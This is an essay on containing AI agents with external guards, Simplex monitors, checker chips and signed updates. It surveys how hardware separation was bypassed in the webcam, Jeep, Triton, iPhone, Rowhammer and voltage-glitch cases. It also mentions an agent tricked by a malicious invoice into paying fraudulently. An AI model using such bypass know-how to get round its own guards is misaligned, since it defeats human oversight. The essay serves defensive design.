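CSER is right about this, as an example from Alfonseca and colleagues illustrates. A busy beaver is a very small program that writes the most symbols possible for its size before stopping. The one with five internal states takes 47,176,870 steps. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, but in 2024 mathematicians finished proving that this one holds the five-state record.

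CSER also argued that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This argument was more persuasive in 2021 than it is now for agents that write and run their own code. Engineers could still restrict the language an agent writes in, for example by banning loops without a fixed limit, so that every program is certain to stop, though a program could still do harm before it stops.

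### Does a guard outside the AI escape the proof?

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy reply that such proofs apply only to safeguards in the AI's own code, which have to predict its behaviour, and not to safeguards in its environment.

This fails as an argument about location, because the proof doesn't depend on where Harm runs. A separate chip can't compute an uncomputable function any more than the main processor can.

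The point about prediction is much stronger. The proof rules out a guard that always reaches a decision, stops every harmful run and permits every harmless one. It doesn't cover a guard that sometimes blocks harmless runs. The 2021 proposal treats all unknown code as suspected malware "without additional analysis or evidence". It would block HaltHarm immediately, whether or not T ever stops, because the program's hash isn't on the list.

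A guard can also wait while a program runs. If the harmful action requires a certain command on a certain wire, the guard can block that command when it arrives. The guard doesn't have to predict whether the command will come.

The designer of a simple fixed guard must choose between blocking too much and letting harm through. Blocking by default also stops every harmless new program, including an agent's short scripts. A guard that permits any communication at all may permit a harmful message. Alfonseca and colleagues mention Yampolskiy's earlier idea of limiting a confined AI to yes-or-no answers, which a very simple circuit could enforce. But if an engineer asks whether a bridge design is sound, a false "yes" could kill people, and the circuit cannot detect that the answer is false.

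Allowing an AI agent to send a wider range of messages makes it more useful but makes the messages harder for the guard to check. If the agent can send only one of 50 fixed messages, each carries at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information, whereas a 1,000-character email can contain a working program.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy accept that their tools for detecting rule violations will raise false alarms and miss some violations. Misses matter more against an attacker who can keep trying. If a network filter misses one malicious message in 1,000, and each attempt is independent, the attacker has an even chance of getting one through within about 690 attempts. The filter is much more useful if someone disconnects the machine after the first blocked message.

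### A simple checker for a complicated producer

The most promising way round these limits is to make the complicated component produce something that is easy to check. Lui Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) illustrates this with sorting. In its example, a fast sorting program is too complex to verify, while a slow one has been proved correct. The fast program sorts the list, then a small checker goes through the result once, comparing each item with the next to confirm that they are in order. For a million items, that takes 999,999 comparisons.

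The checker alone would accept a list of a million zeros, so a second small component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct even if the fast program is malicious.

A supplier can also attach a proof that a program obeys a stated rule, which the computer checks before running the program. Schneider discusses this method, called proof-carrying code. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The computer rejects any program without a valid proof, even if the program is harmless. The rule has to be exact, such as "never writes outside its own memory", so the method can't be used for "does no harm".

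### Checking a processor's results

In *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (2019), Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues applied the idea to the main processor. They were concerned about hidden hardware faults as well as malicious software. A processor that multiplies even one pair of 64-bit numbers incorrectly can let an attacker who knows the pair break RSA, a widely used form of encryption.

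The TrustGuard design puts a small chip called the Sentry on the only path between the computer and the outside world. The main processor runs the programs, and the Sentry releases their output only after confirming that it came from correctly running signed software.

The Sentry repeats each calculation, yet it can run at half the processor's speed because the processor sends it the results. Suppose a program computes *x* = 3 × 4 and then *y* = *x* + 5. The processor must finish the multiplication before it starts the addition. The Sentry receives the claimed results, 12 and 17, and can check 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 + 5 = 17 at the same time. If either result is wrong, the Sentry blocks the output.

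The main processor could also misreport what is in memory. TrustGuard therefore protects memory with a tree of cryptographic tags, in which each tag covers the ones below it. The top of the tree stays inside the Sentry, so the rest can sit in ordinary memory.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a 2 GHz processor with a 1 GHz Sentry on 15 test programs. The figures below are averages.

| Configuration | Fewer instructions completed per clock cycle |
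|---|---|
| **Sentry checks 8 instructions at once; 16 GB/s link to the processor** | 15.2% |
| **Sentry checks 4 at once** | 16.8% |
| **Sentry checks 2 at once** | 41.6% |
| **8 GB/s link** | 27.9% |
| **32 GB/s link** | 14.2% |

In the first configuration, the computer used 41 percent more energy, about half of it in the Sentry. An instruction's result waited an average of 56 nanoseconds for approval, which nobody would notice. A prototype of the Sentry took 3,543 lines of hardware code, while three fast processors with public designs took between 15,450 and 22,827. The Sentry is smaller partly because it leaves out the circuits that processors use to guess which instructions will come next.

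These overheads seem acceptable for a machine that guards something valuable, but the design covers only single-core processors. Zhang and colleagues expect that giving each core of a larger processor its own Sentry would need an infeasible amount of bandwidth. The processor also needs modifications to send its results.

The main limitation is that a correctly run program can still do harm. During a Log4Shell attack, a server runs its signed software exactly as written, so the Sentry would release the results. It would also release a fraudulent payment from an AI agent misled by a malicious invoice. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees don't cover flaws in signed software, secrets leaked through timing, or attacks that only stop the machine from working.

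They suggest an extension that brings the design closer to Sha's sorting example. A large untrusted program could search for a solution to thousands of logical conditions, using any number of cores. A short signed program would then test the solution, and the Sentry would check only the short program. A wrong solution would fail the test no matter how many bugs the large program contained.

### Simplex: checking whether recovery is still possible

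A robot's next movement has no exact test like the one for a sorted list, so Sha's Simplex architecture tests whether the system could still recover afterwards. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, well-understood controller stands by. A monitor works out what state each command would lead to. If the simple controller might be unable to recover from that state, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over. Any other command goes ahead, even if nobody can say whether it is the best one.

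Suppose a delivery robot moves at speed *v*, can brake at rate *a*, and receives a new command every *T* seconds. It can safely continue at the same speed for one more period if its distance *d* from the nearest obstacle satisfies

*d* ≥ *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*).

With *a* = 2 m/s² and *T* = 0.1 s, it needs 1.2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second and 4.4 metres from 4 metres per second. The monitor needs only a few numbers, no matter how complicated the AI that chooses the route is.

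Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated new software, and its backup uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the backup can handle.

The monitor and the backup need protection from the complex controller. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* that protecting only the control application leaves it exposed to faults in the operating system and the processor. Their version of Simplex therefore divides the work between hardware and software, and Sha proposes putting the trusted part in an FPGA. After the Stuxnet worm showed that malware could attack industrial equipment, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, adapted Simplex to defend against deliberate attacks.

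Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the architecture with neural networks on a small wheeled rover and on a pendulum that has to balance upright. The networks ran under Linux in one virtual machine. The monitor and the backup controller ran in another, which also handled the sensors and motors. For the pendulum, the team calculated the region from which the backup could recover. The rover was too complicated for that, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. In both systems, the backup prevented failures caused by the networks. However, both virtual machines shared one chip, so they depended on the hypervisor to keep them separate.

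*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, describes the purpose of such a layer as limiting an AI controller's authority without trying to verify the controller. This aim is realistic, but the limits cover only the dangers that engineers have put into the equations, so a robot that never hits anything could still deliver medicine to the wrong patient.

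Office work often has records to check against, though it has no equation for a recoverable state. Many companies pay an invoice only if it matches both an order and a delivery record. On the payment server, the AI agent could read invoices in any format and propose payments, while a small checker compared the supplier, amount and order number against those records. The checker would stop an invented invoice, but not a fraudulent order that a manager had approved. It would need to get the orders and delivery records from somewhere the main processor can't write to, because otherwise an attacker could edit all three documents to match.

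## How has software got past hardware separation?

Software has usually got past hardware separation by a route that the designers overlooked or somebody left open. An invoice checker on a payment server, for example, is useful only while the main processor can't rewrite its records. Barriers of this kind have failed in laptops, cars, phones, graphics cards and a petrochemical plant. The attacks succeeded because an assumption about the hardware, or about the people running it, was false, and none of them broke the mathematics of encryption.

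### The camera light

In 2008, Lower Merion School District in Pennsylvania gave its students MacBooks with remote-control software. Over the next 18 months, school officials used the software to capture more than 30,000 images from the laptops' cameras. A green light beside the camera came on briefly each time, as designed, and some teachers were worried enough to cover their own lenses.

People trusted the webcam's light because it was part of the circuit. The camera contained an image sensor and a microcontroller, a small processor that sent the pictures to the computer. One wire ran from the microcontroller to both the sensor's standby input and the light. One voltage put the sensor on standby and turned the light off, and the other turned both on. On a forum for people who spied on others through webcams, users wanted to disable the light but agreed they couldn't, because it was "built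 into the hardware".

In *iSeeYou*, Brocker and Checkoway (2014) showed that an ordinary program could turn off a laptop camera's indicator light while the camera was recording. One wire controlled both the light and the sensor's standby mode, but the sensor had a setting that made it ignore the wire. Once the camera's microcontroller had changed that setting, the wire controlled only the light. The microcontroller's normal firmware never changed it, but any program could replace that firmware, even without administrator rights. The microcontroller couldn't store firmware permanently, so the laptop sent it a copy when the camera powered up, and the loading command kept working afterwards.

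The microcontroller's core normally has a Harvard architecture, which keeps instructions and data in separate memories, but the camera's version combined the two. Separate memories would have made no difference, because the loading command was designed to replace the instructions.

A reprogrammed camera could also act as a keyboard. In one test, Brocker and Checkoway ran a program inside a virtual machine, which is supposed to confine whatever runs in it. The program reprogrammed the camera, which then typed commands into the real computer. The attack worked only if the user had already connected the camera to the virtual machine.

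New firmware couldn't solve the problem, because a fixed circuit in the microcontroller handled the loading command and the firmware could not block it. Brocker and Checkoway wrote a kernel extension that blocked the command when ordinary programs sent it, but an attacker who controlled the kernel could remove the extension.

A lasting repair needed different hardware. One of Brocker and Checkoway's designs switches the light and the sensor's power together, so the sensor has no electricity when the light is off. They also recommended a microcontroller that stores its own firmware and rejects unsigned replacements. The attack applied to cameras that Apple built into its computers until about 2008, and they made no claim about later ones. The microphone switch in Apple's recent laptops is a sounder design than the old camera light because it disconnects the microphone, while the light relied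 on a signal whose meaning software could change.

### The Jeep's second chip

The small computers that run a car's brakes, steering and engine exchange messages over shared wires called a CAN bus. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee had two of these buses, and its touchscreen radio was connected to both. The radio's main chip ran an operating system and had a mobile internet connection, but only a second chip could send messages on either bus. Someone who took over the main chip could therefore change the music, the fan speed and the screen display, but apparently couldn't control the brakes.

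Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two security researchers, tested hardware separation on a car they had bought. They explained in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015) that the main chip ran a service that accepted commands without a password. Any device on Sprint's mobile network could reach the service from anywhere in the country.

The researchers then found that the main chip could install new firmware on the second chip, which didn't check for a signature. The manufacturer had intended these updates to come only from a USB stick, but software on the main chip enforced that rule, and the researchers already controlled the main chip. With altered firmware, the second chip passed on whatever messages they wanted. They could interfere with the brakes and the steering, though they could fully control the steering only at low speed.

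The payment server had the same weakness when its main processor could rewrite the flash chip that stored the security chip's code. In the Jeep, the chips were separated in normal operation but not during an update. The lack of documentation delayed the researchers most. They spent several weeks working out how the second chip's firmware operated, longer than they spent on any other part of the project.

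A scan of the network found 2,695 cars with the exposed service. Very few turned up twice, which suggested that the scan had reached only a small share of the total. Valasek and Miller estimated that between 292,000 and 471,000 cars were vulnerable. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million cars in July 2015.

The company's update made the car reject incoming connections, and Sprint blocked the traffic on its network. Both changes keep attackers out of the main chip, but the main chip can still reprogram the second chip. If someone found another way into the radio, only a signature check on the second chip would protect the brakes.

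According to *Free Fall Hacking Tesla From Wireless To CAN Bus*, Tesla introduced code signing ten days after researchers reported a wireless attack on its Model S. Code signing is a better fix than blocking individual routes into the outer system, because it doesn't depend on finding them all.

### The key at the petrochemical plant

Schneider Electric makes the Triconex line of industrial safety controllers. The model in this case had three processors that ran the same program and voted on every output, so that one faulty processor couldn't cause an accident. It also had a key switch, and was supposed to refuse new programs when the switch was set to run mode.

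Attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers at a plant in the Middle East in June and August 2017. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they moved through the plant's office and control networks into the safety system. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

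*TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that the key was in the programming position while the plant was operating. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* notes that the safety system was also connected to the plant's operations network, contrary to recommended practice. With the key in that position, the controller accepted the attackers' program much as it would have accepted an engineer's. The voting gave no protection because it compares three copies of the same program, and all three would be malicious.

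Dragos, which hadn't received all of the files, concluded in December 2017 that the malware used no inherent flaw in the product. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), a later analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, found one. A program on the controller was supposed to have limited privileges, but the malware exploited a flaw in the firmware to escape those limits and alter the firmware's copy in memory. The open switch therefore left the privilege limits as a second barrier, and they also failed.

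The altered firmware then carried out the attackers' commands in every key position, including run mode. The malware had also changed a check that compared the firmware in memory with the permanent copy, so the controller couldn't be relied on to detect the change. The attackers had changed only the copy in memory, so a full restart would have removed the malicious code.

The plant escaped serious harm partly by luck. The malware had bugs, several controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant shut down safely. Investigators looking for the cause found the intruders. The FBI warned that the malware gave its operators complete remote control of the safety system, which could have cost lives if the plant had entered a dangerous state. Putting the plant in that state would have required a second step. Dragos thought such an attack was much more likely to force a shutdown, because causing physical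 damage takes detailed knowledge of the particular plant.

Schneider Electric released a corrected version in June 2018, and newer controllers use digital certificates to identify the computer that programs them. CISA points out that this protection is incomplete, because an attacker who controls the engineers' workstation can use the certificates stored on it.

The FBI also recommends an alarm on operators' screens whenever a key is in the programming position, along with regular audits of the keys. Without an alarm, nobody has a reason to check a controller in the wrong mode, because it seems to work normally. A spring-loaded switch that returned to run mode when released would depend even less on people's memory, but an engineer would have to hold it throughout a long update.

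### The iPhone's undocumented circuit

In 2023, the security company Kaspersky discovered spyware on its own employees' iPhones, part of a campaign it called Operation Triangulation. The attack began with an iMessage attachment, which the phone processed without showing the user anything, and it exploited four previously unknown flaws.

By the middle of the attack, the intruders could read and write the phone's memory, including most of the kernel's. On recent iPhones, hardware guards certain sensitive regions, such as the tables that control which memory a program can use. This is meant to stop an attacker who can write to the rest of the kernel's memory from taking full control of the phone.

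Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), of Kaspersky, found that the attackers had bypassed this protection with a circuit that Apple's software never used. When given data, a destination address and a short check value, the circuit wrote the data to that address itself. It was in iPhone chips from the A12 to the A16 and in the M1 chip in Macs. The researchers searched the firmware, Apple's published source code and the files that list a device's hardware, and found no mention of it.

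The check value was only 20 bits long, and the researchers first took it for a secret code. In January 2024, the hardware expert Hector Martin recognised it as an error-correcting code, which memory uses to repair bits that change by accident. The circuit was therefore probably a test feature that gave engineers direct access to the processor's cache, with a check value that was never meant to keep anyone out. Nobody outside the attack knows how the intruders learned about the circuit. They might have found it by experiment, but without documentation they would have had to work out several registers, the error-correcting code and the right order of operations.

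Larin and colleagues concluded that advanced hardware protections are useless against a sophisticated attacker as long as other hardware features can bypass them. "Useless" is a little too strong, because the protection forced the attackers to find and use an extra flaw. Apple's separate lock on kernel code also seems to have held up better. The attackers didn't use the circuit to change that code, and when Larin tried to, it worked only once. The other attempts crashed the phone with an error from the memory controller, which enforces the lock.

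The case casts more doubt on the evidence for such protections than on the idea behind them. Engineers can test whether a filter blocks every route they have listed, but they won't list a test circuit they have forgotten. Larin had already found a similar problem in Sony's PlayStation disc drives, which still contained a way of writing to memory that newer firmware no longer used. Outsiders can look for such leftovers in public designs like OpenTitan's and Caliptra's, though Caliptra's covers only one block of a larger chip.

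In iOS 16.6, Apple fixed the flaw by adding the circuit's addresses to a list that the kernel checks before it lets software use a region of memory. Because an update can't remove a circuit from phones already sold, a hardware protection on these phones now depends partly on a software list.

### Memory rows that disturb each other

The address filter on the payment server works only if a write to one address leaves every other address unchanged. This is not quite true in DRAM, the main memory of nearly all computers. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge, and the charges are packed together in rows. The charges leak, so the memory has to refresh every row many times a second.

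Opening a row to read or write it slightly disturbs the charges next to it. If a program opens the same rows often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. This effect is called Rowhammer. The program uses only addresses it is allowed to use, so a filter that blocks writes to a range of addresses has nothing to block, even though a bit inside that range has changed.

Repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel described this problem, known as Rowhammer, in 2014, after finding it in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. In 2015, a team at Google used it to gain control of a Linux kernel from an ordinary program by flipping bits in the tables that control access to memory. Manufacturers responded with circuits that look for heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours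 early.

Until recently, almost all of this research concerned the memory attached to main processors. AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They produced only eight, but found at least one in every memory bank they tested, despite the built-in defences.

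A few flipped bits can ruin an AI model. In the common 16-bit number format, flipping one bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that one flipped bit in the earlier GPUHammer tests cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an image-recognition model whose accuracy fell from 69.8 percent to 0.1 percent after 13 of its 93 million bits changed. The 2021 proposal's executable watchdog wouldn't detect this, because the weights file on the drive would still have the right hash.

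At first, the damage stayed within the graphics card. Then *GPUBreach* (2026) showed that an attacker could flip bits in the card's memory tables, gain access to all of its memory, and from there take over the main processor. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, also describes attacks that cross from the graphics card to other components.

Nvidia's main advice was to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few extra bits with each piece of data. A typical version can correct one wrong bit per piece and detect two, but three or more may get past it. ECC works well against accidental errors, which are rare and scattered, but an attacker can keep causing errors until enough of them fall in the same piece of data.

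Nvidia had recommended ECC for a year when researchers at the University of Toronto defeated it, according to Amir (2026) in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*. Their attack, *GPUThor* (2026), uses irregular memory access patterns to cause more bit flips. The attacker needs only permission to run programs on the GPU, which every customer who shares a GPU in the cloud has. On an A6000 with ECC switched on, the attack gave the researchers full administrator control of the host computer, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). 송 (2026), in *엔비디아 워크스테이션 GPU, ECC 뚫려 루트 권한까지…GPUThor 공격 공개*, reported that the attack reduced the time this takes from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

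Attacks on graphics cards went from flipping eight bits to taking control of a protected machine in just over a year. These attacks target cards with GDDR6 memory, which are popular in workstations and also used in the cloud. The largest AI chips generally use high-bandwidth memory instead, and the attacks don't show that it has the same weakness.

Another response is to look for the effects of flipped bits. Rahaman and colleagues designed counters for AI chips that record statistics from each layer of a model while it runs, such as how many of its outputs are zero. A small detector compares these statistics with the normal pattern. It was up to 98 percent accurate on image models and between 74 and 95 percent accurate on language models, and it slowed the models by about 10 percent. This could catch a model that has stopped working properly, but it would be of little use against an attack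 on the memory tables, which may leave the model's weights and outputs unchanged.

### Software that controls the voltage

During each tick of a processor's clock, signals have to pass through the circuits and settle before the processor stores the result. If a tick lasts *T* and the signals take time *d*, the result is reliable only when *d* < *T*. Lowering the voltage makes *d* longer, and raising the clock speed makes *T* shorter.

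Suppose the signals in a circuit need 0.4 nanoseconds to produce an answer. At 2 GHz, a clock tick lasts 0.5 nanoseconds, so the answer is ready in time. At 3 GHz, a tick lasts only 0.33 nanoseconds, so the processor may store a wrong answer even though its program and data are correct.

Modern processors let software adjust their voltage and clock speed to save energy. In 2017, Adrian Tang, Simha Sethumadhavan and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University showed that this control can be used to defeat Arm's TrustZone, which divides a chip into a normal and a secure world. Their attack, CLKSCREW, used software in the normal world of an Android phone to push the processor beyond its safe limits while the secure world was working. They used the resulting errors to recover a secret key and to make the secure world accept a program whose signature it should have rejected.

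TrustZone had blocked every forbidden memory request, as designed, but the normal world controlled the energy settings for the circuits that both worlds ran on. The attackers used those settings to influence the secure world through its electricity supply, which nobody had counted as an input, without reading or writing its memory.

Two years later, other researchers used the voltage controls of Intel processors in a similar way to attack SGX, a feature that protects parts of a program from the operating system. Intel released an update that let computer makers lock those controls. A stronger remedy is a circuit that rejects unsafe combinations of speed and voltage whatever the software requests. The manufacturer then has to decide how wide to set the limits, since wider limits save more energy but are less safe.

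These attacks need only software. Someone with physical access to the board can disturb the voltage directly. Kate did this to blow fuses on an Nvidia chip (*Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, 2026).

### What a separate chip prevents

A separate security chip with its own memory, clock and power supply removes the shared hardware that Rowhammer and CLKSCREW rely on. It offers much less protection against the other failures.

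| Failure | Would a separate chip have prevented it? | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera light** | No, the camera already had one | A light that shares the sensor's power; signed firmware |
| **Jeep** | No, the radio already had one | A signature check on the second chip |
| **Triton** | No, the safety controller was a separate computer | A key in run mode; an isolated network |
| **Operation Triangulation** | Yes, if the protected data was in the separate chip | Removing or disabling test circuits before sale |
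| **Rowhammer** | Yes, for data in the chip's own memory | Memory that resists disturbance; checks on data kept elsewhere |
| **CLKSCREW** | Yes, if the main processor can't adjust the chip's supply or clock | Fixed limits on voltage and speed |

Rowhammer affects only nearby rows of memory. If the payment limit is in the security chip's own memory, the main processor can't open any row near it. But small chips often lack space for all their data and may have to keep some in main memory. Timelock Drive keeps its records of locked blocks there, but its cryptographic tags would expose a flipped bit, so the attacker could cause a nuisance but couldn't unlock a block early.

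A separate power supply also helps only if the main processor can't change its settings. On many server boards, the voltage regulators are small programmable chips, and the management controller can send them commands. An attacker who took over that controller might disturb a security chip that shares no memory or processor with it. Designers would need to include the regulators and the clock generator among the parts that can affect the chip. Such links are easy to leave in place, and even the OctopOS prototype had a shared clock.

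The circuit in Operation Triangulation wrote to memory on behalf of the main processor, so it couldn't have reached a separate chip whose memory wasn't connected to the same bus. But a separate chip can also have forgotten test features, and one of them might respond to a message in the mailbox. Keeping the chip small and simple helps, because there are fewer places to search for such features.

In the camera, the Jeep and the plant, a separate processor with its own memory accepted new instructions from the system it was supposed to be independent of. Moving the processor further away wouldn't have prevented this. The designers needed to remove the update route or add a check that the other system couldn't influence.

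A graphics card is also a separate device with its own processor and memory, yet attackers have used it to take over the main processor. *GPUBreach* succeeded even with an IOMMU, which limits the addresses in main memory that a device can write to. The IOMMU can't determine whether the data the card writes to permitted addresses is trustworthy. The software that operates the card runs inside the kernel, and *GPUBreach* recommends re-examining how much that software trusts the card. The camera that typed commands exploited a similar trust, because the computer accepted it as a keyboard.

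If the payment server had a vulnerable graphics card, an attacker with permission to run ordinary programs on the card might gain control of the kernel. They could then send the security chip any payment request they liked. They still couldn't raise the $10,000 daily limit, as long as the chip kept the limit in its own memory and accepted changes only from its keypad.

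## Should the protected part be changeable, and by whom?

If nobody can change the protected part, its mistakes last as long as the device does, but if it accepts updates, an attacker may learn to use the write path. New firmware couldn't repair the old MacBook camera light because the fault was in a fixed circuit, while Miller and Valasek reached the Jeep's brakes through the route meant for updates. Regenscheid's guidelines allow makers either to make a root of trust unchangeable or to verify every change before it takes effect. A mistake in a root of trust is especially serious because, as Regenscheid points out, nothing else in the machine can detect its misbehaviour.

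### A flaw that no update could remove

An iPhone's main processor starts by running SecureROM, a program stored in read-only memory. In September 2019, a programmer known as axi0mX published checkm8, a way to run any code at this stage. It worked on devices with Apple's A5 to A11 chips, including the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X and some iPads, watches and Apple TVs. The programmer put the total at "hundreds of millions" of devices, according to The Register's *Love jailbreaks?* (2019). Apple could fix the flaw in SecureROM in new chips but not in phones it had already sold. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes security warnings, concluded that only replacing the device guaranteed immunity.

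The mistake was a "use-after-free", in which a program gives back a piece of memory and then uses it again. An attacker who changes the contents in between can change what the program does.

The damage was limited. The attacker had to plug the phone into a computer and put it into a special mode for reinstalling its software, so checkm8 couldn't spread over the internet. Hatleback and colleagues also note that restarting the phone undid the attacker's changes. Neither the attacker nor Apple could rewrite the ROM. The attacker also needed the user's passcode or fingerprint to reach data protected by the Secure Enclave.

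Apple's next chip, the A12, was immune to checkm8, but *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that researchers have found a different permanent flaw in that chip and its successor. Exploiting it also requires physical access and the same reinstallation mode, and the flaw involves the USB connection. A ROM that only checked signatures, with no code for USB communication, would have exposed much less code to attack. However, owners would then have no easy way to restore a phone with damaged software.

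### Signing keys that leaked

An updatable part normally accepts new code only if the maker has signed it. *Insider attack resistance* (Willden, 2018) describes two ways an attacker can get around this, which are to find a flaw in the signature check or to get malicious code signed with the real key. The first is hard if the program that checks signatures is small and carefully reviewed. The second is harder to rule out because the keys "must exist somewhere", and the people with access to them can be tricked or threatened.

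AMD's processors accept updates to their microcode, the internal code that determines how some instructions work. Google's security team found that the signature check on these updates relied on an example key from a public NIST document, which let the team forge updates that the processors accepted.

In April 2023, a ransomware group broke into the computer maker MSI and released 1.5 terabytes of its data. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, found 27 keys in it for signing the firmware of 57 products. The data also held four private keys for Intel's Boot Guard, affecting 116 products. Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware against a key whose hash is stored in the machine's fuses. Anyone with the matching private key can sign altered firmware that passes the check, but they still need a way to write it to the flash chip, so a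 write filter remains useful after a leak.

MSI can't easily replace a leaked Boot Guard key, because changing the hash would mean changing the fuses. In 2025, makers were still releasing firmware that relied on leaked keys. In 2022, someone also posted Boot Guard keys for Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel products on GitHub, and in 2025 two keys turned up inside a firmware update for Clevo laptops. In about 10 percent of the firmware that Matrosov and Pagani's company examined in 2024, the master key for secure boot was an untrusted test key, sometimes one containing the words "DO NOT TRUST".

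Using more keys limits the damage from each leak. Matrosov and Pagani found only six different master keys in all of Acer's firmware, while Lenovo used many. Fewer keys are easier to guard, but leaking one means updating every device that relies on it.

### How to limit an update

Many designs combine a small permanent core with a larger part that can change. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Specification*, for example, describes a fixed program that reads the rollback settings and checks the next stage's signature before running it. On the payment server, an update to the security chip could work like this:

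1. The main processor writes the new file to the flash region set aside for updates.
2. The core, in the security chip's ROM, copies the file into private memory and checks the maker's signature.
3. The core checks a second signature, from the company that owns the server.
4. It compares the file's version number with a counter in the chip's fuses and rejects the file if the number is too low.
5. It waits for an employee to enter a code on the keypad.
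6. It installs the file and restarts. Once the new version has run correctly, it raises the counter.

The maker can now repair a mistake in the payment code, though a mistake in the core's own checks would still be permanent.

**The counter** is necessary because a signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the file. Without a counter, an attacker could install an old version signed by the maker and exploit the flaw that the update had removed. The core accepts a file with security version *s* only if *s* is at least *m*, the minimum stored in the fuses. After a successful start, the core raises *m* to *s* if *s* is higher. Nobody can reset a blown fuse, so the minimum never falls.

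The order in step 6 matters because if the core raised the counter first and the new version failed to start, the core would then reject the old version, leaving the chip useless. The recovery copy also has to be recent enough to pass the check.

CHIPS Alliance, which maintains the open Caliptra design, sets aside 128 fuses for the firmware's security version. If each increase uses one fuse, the chip maker could raise the minimum version 128 times, which is plenty if it does so only for security fixes. Another fuse turns the version check off, and the chip maker has to keep attackers from blowing it.

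PCs have a harder problem because they accept start-up programs from many companies, which don't share a single sequence of version numbers. Microsoft therefore distributes a list of forbidden programs and certificates. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* identified 11 old start-up programs that had known flaws but that most PCs still accepted because Microsoft had signed them. An attacker could copy one onto a PC that had never used the software. ESET reported the programs in February 2026, and Microsoft blocked them 113 days later.

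Even an installed fix may not be enough. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reports attacks on diplomatic organisations in Central Asia whose computers had received a patch for the flaw. The attackers reused an old signed program that the computers still accepted because nobody had taken the separate manual steps to block it.

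**Requiring several signatures** protects against the theft of one key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification describes one form, in which the maker vouches for the firmware and the device's owner authorises the update. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing both is 0.25 percent. But if either party loses its key or goes out of business, nobody can repair the device. Requiring any two of three keys avoids this, and raises the attacker's chance only to about 0.7 percent.

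These figures are much too low if the keys are on the same server, or if the owner signs whatever the maker sends. A second signature helps most when the second signer tests the update first, which takes time.

A chip can also have spare keys. Caliptra includes fuses that revoke a maker's keys individually, so a chip can stop accepting a stolen key and rely on another. The maker has to store the spares separately from the key in use, or a thief may take them all at once.

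Requiring **a physical action** stops an attacker who has the keys but can't get to the machine. The Pixel 2 phone's security module similarly requires the owner's password before anyone can replace the firmware that checks it, as Willden explains. Google can force an update, for example to refurbish a returned phone, but this erases the secrets needed to read the user's data. On later Pixels, according to Google (2018), wires run directly from the side buttons to the Titan M security chip, so software can't fake a press.

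A button press shows that someone is at the machine, but that person can't judge from the outside whether the update is sound. Requiring a button press also takes a lot of staff time at scale. If an employee needs five minutes at each server, updating 10,000 servers takes 833 hours.

### A ten-year comparison

A calculation with invented numbers shows when updates are worth their risk. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone finds a flaw in a fixed part, where it can't be repaired. The chance is the same for an updatable part, but the maker repairs each flaw in 0.1 years, or about five weeks. There is also a 0.5 percent chance each year that an attacker permanently takes over the updatable part's update route, perhaps by stealing a key that nobody can revoke.

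Count the part's condition at the end of each year for ten years. A part that fails in year 3 is exposed at the ends of years 3 to 10, which counts as eight years of exposure. If the yearly chance of a lasting failure is *p*, the chance that it has happened by the end of year *k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Adding this up for *k* = 1 to 10 gives the expected exposure:

- For the fixed part, *p* = 0.02 and the sum is 1.04 years.
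- For the updatable part's update route, *p* = 0.005 and the sum is 0.27 years. Repairable flaws add 10 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.02 years, for a total of 0.29.

| Part | From flaws | From a captured update route | Total years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | 1.04 | 0 | 1.04 |
| **Updatable** | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| **Updatable, half a year to repair** | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| **Updatable, 1% yearly capture** | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
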